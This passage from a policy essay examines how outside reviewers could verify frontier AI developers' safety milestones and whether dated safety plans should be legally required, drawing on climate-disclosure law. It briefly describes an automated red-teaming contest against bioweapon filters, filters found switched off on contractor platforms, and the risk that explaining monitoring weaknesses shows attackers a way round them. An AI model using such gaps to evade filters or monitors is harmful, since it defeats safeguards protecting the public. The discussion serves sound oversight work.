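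| A new run on questions the reviewer chooses | Shows whether the result holds up | The system does much worse |
| A list of the places where the filters are switched on | Shows how much protection they provide | Some uses of the model have no filter |

The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a single run had an even chance of beating the best human entry on a question, the best of ten independent runs would beat it 99.9% of the time. That wouldn't make the contest unfair, since the human entry is also the best of many, but the reviewer would have to report how much time, money and computing power each side used.

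The list of weaknesses is the most important item for the goal Anthropic set. Suppose the participants found ten different ways past the filters, and the system found an eleventh that worked better than any of them. The system would win every comparison, even though it had found only one of the eleven weaknesses. Once Anthropic had fixed that one, it would need the participants' findings again.

A reviewer could rescore the entries quickly, since there are at most 48, 24 from each side. Finding reviewers would be harder, because the entries may contain real information about biological weapons and very few experts can both judge them and be trusted with them. An obvious candidate would be a biosecurity organisation such as SecureBio, which Clubic names as one of Anthropic's other evaluation partners.

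The reviewer would reject the claim if the new scores reversed most of the results, or if the system had copied the human entries. Even if everything was in order, an unqualified confirmation would go too far, because the goal covered chemical weapons as well and the reported comparison did not. The reviewer might write something like this:

> We can confirm that the company met part of its goal. The system ran as described, and outside experts agreed that it beat the best human entry on these eight biology questions. It also found more kinds of weakness than all the bounty participants combined. The company did not test it on chemical weapons, so we can't confirm that part of the goal. We did not assess whether the participants are as skilled as a state-backed attacker.

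The last item in the table concerns the use of the filters rather than the contest, so it is easy to overlook. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic found the gap itself, after overlooking those platforms in its February Risk Report, and raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but admits that the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Even an excellent red-teaming system would not have found the gap by attacking the filters that were switched on.

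### Too few reviewers, and who pays them

The same few organisations do much of the outside checking. METR reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, has staff inside the company, is about to study OpenAI's largest training run and has been looking into incidents at both companies. If METR has a blind spot, so does much of the industry's outside checking. The review teams may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

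Funding for outside reviewers is beginning to arrive. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help new reviewers get started by promising to work with them, because people are more likely to found an organisation if they know it will have something to do. Developers may also use AI to review their own work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. This could be a cheap way to catch mistakes, but it can't count as independent, especially when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

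Companies that publish climate data usually pay their own assurers, and AI developers may do the same. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they examine.

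METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by relying on donations and refusing payment. It does accept free use of the companies' models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports, and it cannot do its work without their permission. An evaluator that depends on access may be almost as reluctant to offend as one that depends on fees. A law that guaranteed access would help. Anthropic's policy proposal on evaluators, due on 15 December, is meant to cover their funding, access and independence.

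### Redactions and disagreements

Redactions have made METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up harder to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this, saying "We redacted a lot", but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a real safety argument, but withholding the causes also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the redactions.

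Evaluators can at least tell readers when information has been withheld. For its November review of Anthropic's August report, METR had to let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but it kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. Leaks are also a reasonable concern. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

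Redaction should be less of a problem for milestones than for risk estimates. An evaluator can publish "the monitoring covered 93% of research systems on 1 January" without revealing how the monitoring works or which systems it missed. Publicly explaining why the monitoring is weak would be harder, because the explanation could show an attacker how to get past it.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as safe, and better access won't always resolve the disagreement. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August report and a good deal of other internal data, and still disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results mean much outside the settings where researchers ran the tests. A model could pass an agreed test that two equally qualified reviewers consider worthless.

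Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to explain where they disagree with the company, and Apollo's reports on OpenAI will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Reviewers of safety milestones could do both. A reviewer could judge separately whether the developer did the work, whether the work met the test, and whether the test was a good one, and a second reviewer could publish a different opinion of the test. If the developer asked for opinions of the test before starting the work, it could still change the test.

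## Should frontier developers be required to publish dated safety plans?

An outside reviewer can check a safety milestone only if the developer has set one. Anthropic keeps a dated public roadmap, but only its own policy requires it, and Anthropic can rewrite that policy. The laws in California, New York and the EU don't require dated research goals. The case for requiring developers to publish them is therefore mostly an inference from climate reporting, where the UK government has been debating a similar requirement since 2021.

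In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic proposed a narrower law that would require the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a system card for each model they deploy. They would certify that they follow their framework, and the law would forbid them to lie about their compliance, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. Smaller companies would be exempt, with possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

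The proposal came seven months before Anthropic published its roadmap, so it doesn't show that the company would oppose a duty to publish dated goals.

Some critics think Anthropic's approach to regulation goes too far. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to promote state rules that damage start-ups. The 2025 proposal may also be too weak. WWF-UK argues that several British disclosure rules, including those on the gender pay gap and modern slavery, fell short of their aims because companies certified their own reports.

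### What a duty would add

Safety plans are easier to compare when they share a format. Suppose five AI developers filed such plans, and four aimed to monitor all their internal AI agents by mid-2027 and the fifth by the end of 2028. The fifth might have a good reason, but its staff, customers and regulators would know to ask for it. At present, they would have to notice that one company's framework describes monitoring more vaguely than another's.

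Safety plans could also show governments which policies the industry is waiting for. Aldersgate Group (2025), a British alliance that campaigns for a sustainable economy, told the UK government that its consultation had left out one use of transition plans, a "feedback loop". In a loop of this kind described by WWF-UK, companies identify in their plans the policies that hold them back, and officials use this information when they write new policies. WWF-UK suggests that a central government team manage this process, because officials won't use the plans unless someone organises the work.

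Disclosing dependencies on other companies might be even more useful in AI safety plans than in climate transition plans. Google DeepMind has warned that its protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, and OpenAI has complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. If five developers each list the other four as a dependency, they are all waiting for one another. A regulator with all five plans could see this and set a common rule.

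Finally, a legal duty to publish would make it harder to drop a goal quietly. When OpenAI wrote about automated research in September 2026, it did not mention its 2023 promise to solve alignment by July 2027, and no law required it to. Anthropic made a related argument in 2025, saying that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models become more powerful. The same reasoning applies to roadmaps, because a developer has the most reason to stop publishing them when its safety work is falling behind, which is also when outsiders most need the information.

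### Would developers aim low or go quiet?

A developer required to publish goals can choose ones it is sure to meet and keep its more ambitious plans private. Climate specialists call such silence greenhushing. Some of the financial firms that WWF-UK consulted worried about legal liability for their transition plans, and WWF-UK warns that such worries could lead companies to leave out ambitious work.

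When the consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 2022, about a quarter of those with science-based targets did not plan to publicise them. In the study of 1,041 targets for 2020, 31% of the companies never reported an outcome.

A duty to report on every earlier goal would address developers' silence about bad results. It would do much less about plans they never publish, because a regulator can't easily tell what is missing. But the companies in both studies were mostly free to say nothing, so their silence counts against voluntary publication at least as much as against mandatory publication.

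The law should not punish a developer simply for missing a goal. Suppose developer A sets ten goals that it is 60% sure of meeting, and meets six. Developer B sets ten that it is 95% sure of meeting, and meets nine. B meets more goals, but A predicted its results just as well and may have done more for safety. A fine for each missed goal would encourage A to set only goals it is nearly sure of meeting. If both had to publish their confidence in advance, as Anthropic has done for several of its goals, readers could take the difficulty of the goals into account.

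A law could also require developers to set at least one dated goal in each main area of safety, or to explain why they have none and say when they will decide on one. Anthropic retired its alignment goal in October 2026 without saying when it would decide on a new one. These rules would expose easy goals and gaps, but they would not make a reluctant developer set ambitious goals.

### Could a missed goal end up in court?

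The UK government acknowledges the legal objection in *Transition plan requirements* (2025), the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's consultation on the government's promise to make plans mandatory. The consultation warns that companies may publish worse or less ambitious plans if they expect high legal risk. IRSG, which represents the UK financial industry on regulation, raised concerns about liability for companies and their directors, especially if the law also required companies to carry out their plans.

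A developer that publishes no safety plan can still be sued. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards can already influence American negligence cases, because courts ask which precautions were reasonable, not only which were common. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost, so the court found the owner at fault. By the same logic, a developer that left out a cheap safeguard might be liable even if its rivals had also left it out.

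Kierans and colleagues also argue that good documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers. They cite nuclear energy research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce a company's liability. Dated goals may be riskier than such records. If a developer planned a safeguard for June, postponed it, and then had an accident in September that the safeguard would have prevented, the victims' lawyers could use the plan to show that the developer knew about the danger and thought it could act in time.

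Securities law has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because investors want forecasts but companies fear lawsuits if the forecasts turn out wrong. A 1995 US law created a "safe harbour" that protects companies from certain lawsuits over forecasts. Investors generally can't win damages if the company labelled the forecast as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. The protection doesn't bind the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, or cover statements made in a company's first public sale of shares.

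Many American courts apply the safe harbour for forecasts if a company either gave good enough warnings or did not know the forecast was false. A company that gave such warnings may therefore be protected even if its executives privately doubted the forecast. The SEC's 2024 climate rules would have extended the safe harbour to transition plans, but they never took effect, and the SEC is now rescinding them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Abandons Mandatory Climate Reporting For Listed Companies* (2026).

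Under British law, liability depends more on what the directors knew. They have to compensate their company for a false statement only if they knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. WWF-UK explains that a similar standard covers claims under the Financial Services and Markets Act, and that the claimant has to prove the knowledge or recklessness. The UK has also extended this standard to some forecasts in prospectuses, the documents companies issue when they offer shares. Prospectuses are usually subject to a stricter negligence standard.

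In Australia, private parties generally can't sue over what a company says about its transition plan in reports covering financial years that begin between 2025 and 2027, but the regulator can. This temporary protection gives companies time to learn how to write such plans without leaving them free to mislead.

The British standard would probably suit AI safety plans best. Suppose a developer says in January that its monitoring will cover all internal research by December, and it misses the date. It should be protected from claims that the plan was misleading if its schedule was realistic and an important supplier failed, but not if its engineers had told the board that the work would take until the following summer, no matter how many warnings the plan included. WWF-UK similarly prefers to clarify the existing standard and is wary of new safe harbours.

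The protection should also cover only claims about the plan. Someone injured by an AI system should be able to sue over the injury whether or not the developer's forecasts were honest. And the plan should be separate from the safety framework that SB 53 requires developers to follow, so that the developer must legally report a missed research goal but does not break the law by missing it.

### Secrets, outdated forms and false comfort

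A published plan could help attackers. If a developer announces that it will fix a security weakness by July, a thief knows to strike before then. The public version could instead give the general area of work, the date and the share completed, while a regulator receives the details. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would similarly let developers redact sensitive information.

Rivals might also learn from a published plan, and a developer could use this as an excuse to withhold embarrassing facts. The ISSB lets companies leave out some commercially sensitive information about opportunities, but not about risks. The same distinction would work fairly well for AI. A developer could keep a promising research method secret but would have to disclose that its monitoring was six months late. Developers might also worry that announcing when they would hold back a model could look like an agreement not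 to compete. WWF-UK wants the UK government to clarify how competition law applies to climate plans, and an AI law would need similar guidance.

Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for a fixed form. Anthropic warned in 2025 that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating models become outdated within months. This is a good argument against a law that names particular tests, but a much weaker one against a law that requires a goal, a metric, a date, the dependencies and any changes since the last report. A law could leave the details to guidance that a regulator can update quickly. The FCA, the UK regulator, proposed something similar in its January 2026 consultation, *Aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures with international standards*, which suggested that companies with a transition plan "may wish to use" the IFRS Foundation's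 guidance.

Perhaps the hardest objection is that a plan may reassure people without protecting them. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An AI developer could likewise publish a tidy plan, meet most of the plan's goals and still have no idea how to control its next model.

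A good form would make this harder by asking developers to list the problems they don't know how to solve and to put missed goals at the top of each report. But politicians could still treat the plans as a substitute for limits on what developers may build, and the duty to publish could then leave the public worse off. WWF-UK recalls that Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said in 2015 that better climate disclosure would also need action from governments and new technology from business.

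### Investors or the public?

IFRS S2 and the UK's version of it are both written for investors. The *Government response to the consultation on UK Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026) confirms that the UK version keeps the financial materiality test, which covers only information that could affect investors' decisions.

Suppose a developer's shares are worth $1 trillion, and one of its models has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the shareholders can lose at most the value of their shares, so their expected loss is no more than $1 billion. A $5 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be worth its cost to the public but not to the shareholders. A plan written only for shareholders could reasonably give that safeguard low priority.

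The EU uses a wider test called double materiality. A company covered by the EU's reporting standards must disclose a matter if it could affect the company's finances, or if the company has a significant effect on people or the environment. The company judges a harmful effect by how grave it is, how many people or places it reaches and how hard it is to repair. If the harm has not yet happened, the company also considers how likely it is, though severity takes precedence for harm to human rights. A company would therefore find it hard to leave out a small chance of a disaster that would kill many people.

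The next table applies both tests to a hypothetical AI developer.

| Possible item in the plan | Investor test | EU test |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against requests for help with biological weapons | Yes, if a failure could bring lawsuits, new rules or lost customers | Yes, because people could die |
| Monitoring of AI agents used only inside the company | Yes, if an incident could be costly for the company | Yes, if the agents could seriously harm outsiders |
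| Customers replacing junior staff with AI | Only if a backlash could hurt the business | Probably |
| A safety delay that lets a rival launch first | Yes, if it could cost the company significant sales | Yes, for the same reason, because the EU test also counts the company's finances |

The investor test can still lead companies to disclose information that matters to the public. For instance, Anthropic discussed its threshold for automated AI research in a stock market filing in November 2026. But the first two rows show that the test is unreliable, because whether the public learns about a danger depends on whether it threatens the company's profits.

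The EU's test is too broad for a safety plan. General-purpose AI affects jobs, schools, elections and electricity use, and a plan covering all of these could make the few pages on catastrophic risk hard to find. A narrower test could ask only whether a model might cause very serious harm to people outside the company. SB 53 already has a threshold of this kind, set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Effects on jobs and the environment could go in a separate report.

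The UK government has not settled whether a standalone climate plan should use the financial test or a broader one. In its consultation on this question, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero worried that a plan using the financial test might largely repeat the annual report. AI developers face the same choice, and a separate safety plan has little point if it contains only what investors would have learned anyway.

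### Four ways to write the rule

| Design | Closest climate example | What a developer with no plan must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | The UK's reporting standards when first issued | Nothing | Developers can stop when the news is bad |
| Disclosure only if a plan exists | IFRS S2's rule on transition plans | Nothing | It rewards having no plan |
| Publish or explain why not | The FCA's rule for listed companies from 2027 | Give a reason | Developers can all give the same vague reason |
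| Mandatory plan, with protection for honest forecasts and a confidential version | The UK government's option of mandatory plans, with additions | Write and publish one | Developers can still set easy goals, and the regulator needs expert staff |

Voluntary publication can spread widely. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero cites CDP's finding that over 70% of FTSE 100 companies were already doing some transition planning in 2023. But the government had been promising compulsory plans since 2021, and some companies were probably preparing for them. Anthropic hoped other developers would publish roadmaps after it did, but there has been little sign of this.

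A duty that applies only to developers with a plan would be the worst of the four for AI. Anthropic would have to explain its missed goals and changed deadlines, while a rival with no roadmap would have nothing to report. A lawyer might then advise Anthropic to stop calling its roadmap a plan, or to stop writing one. IFRS S2 reduces this problem by requiring companies to disclose any climate target, even if they have no formal plan. Companies also report their emissions even if they have set no target, but AI safety has no equivalent figure.

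A "publish or explain why not" rule removes the advantage of having no plan. The UK government considered this as its first option and acknowledged that it might produce inconsistent plans. The FCA chose it for listed companies partly because it thought requiring plans was inappropriate while the government was still consulting. About a third of respondents to the FCA wanted compulsory reporting on sustainability matters other than climate, and argued that "comply or explain" could lead to under-reporting, according to Mondaq's *The UK Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026).

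The explanations would probably be more useful in AI than in climate reporting, because there are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to question each one. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain why it can set a date for an automated AI researcher but not for the safeguards that system will need. Scientific uncertainty would be a weak reason, because the company already schedules other uncertain research.

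Several groups want the UK to make climate plans mandatory, but they disagree about how far the duty should go. *UKSIF response* (Warwick Thompson, 2025), written for a British sustainable investment association, recommends a "pathway approach" to mandatory disclosure. PRI, an international network of investors, would also gradually require companies to carry out their plans, but only "through best endeavours". ClientEarth's *Transition plan requirements consultation* (2025) supports a duty to develop, disclose and implement plans that match the Paris Agreement's goal. None of these groups was proposing a rule for AI.

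Requiring AI developers to carry out every research goal in their safety plans would be a mistake, because they should drop research that isn't working. But a developer can always keep a precondition, such as a promise not to use a model until its monitoring is ready, by waiting. In the UK government's consultation, a duty to implement would similarly cover only the parts of a plan under the company's operational control. An AI law could require developers to report honestly on their research goals and obey their preconditions, although some would then write fewer preconditions unless the law required a minimum set.

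The mandatory plan looks like the best of the four designs, mainly because a developer could not avoid it by having no plan or giving a vague excuse. A government could start with "publish or explain" and make plans compulsory a year later, much like UKSIF's pathway. If AI can automate research as early as 2027, the government would not have time for the many years of preparation that the UK has spent on climate plans.

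The confidential version would give the regulator what the public version leaves out, such as unfixed weaknesses, the staff and computing power assigned to each goal, and forecasts of when models will reach dangerous capabilities. Developers already send fuller documents to the EU's AI Office under the Code of Practice. A developer could publish a reassuring summary and keep the bad news in the private file, so the law should let the regulator compare the two and publicly warn readers if the summary is misleading, without revealing confidential details.
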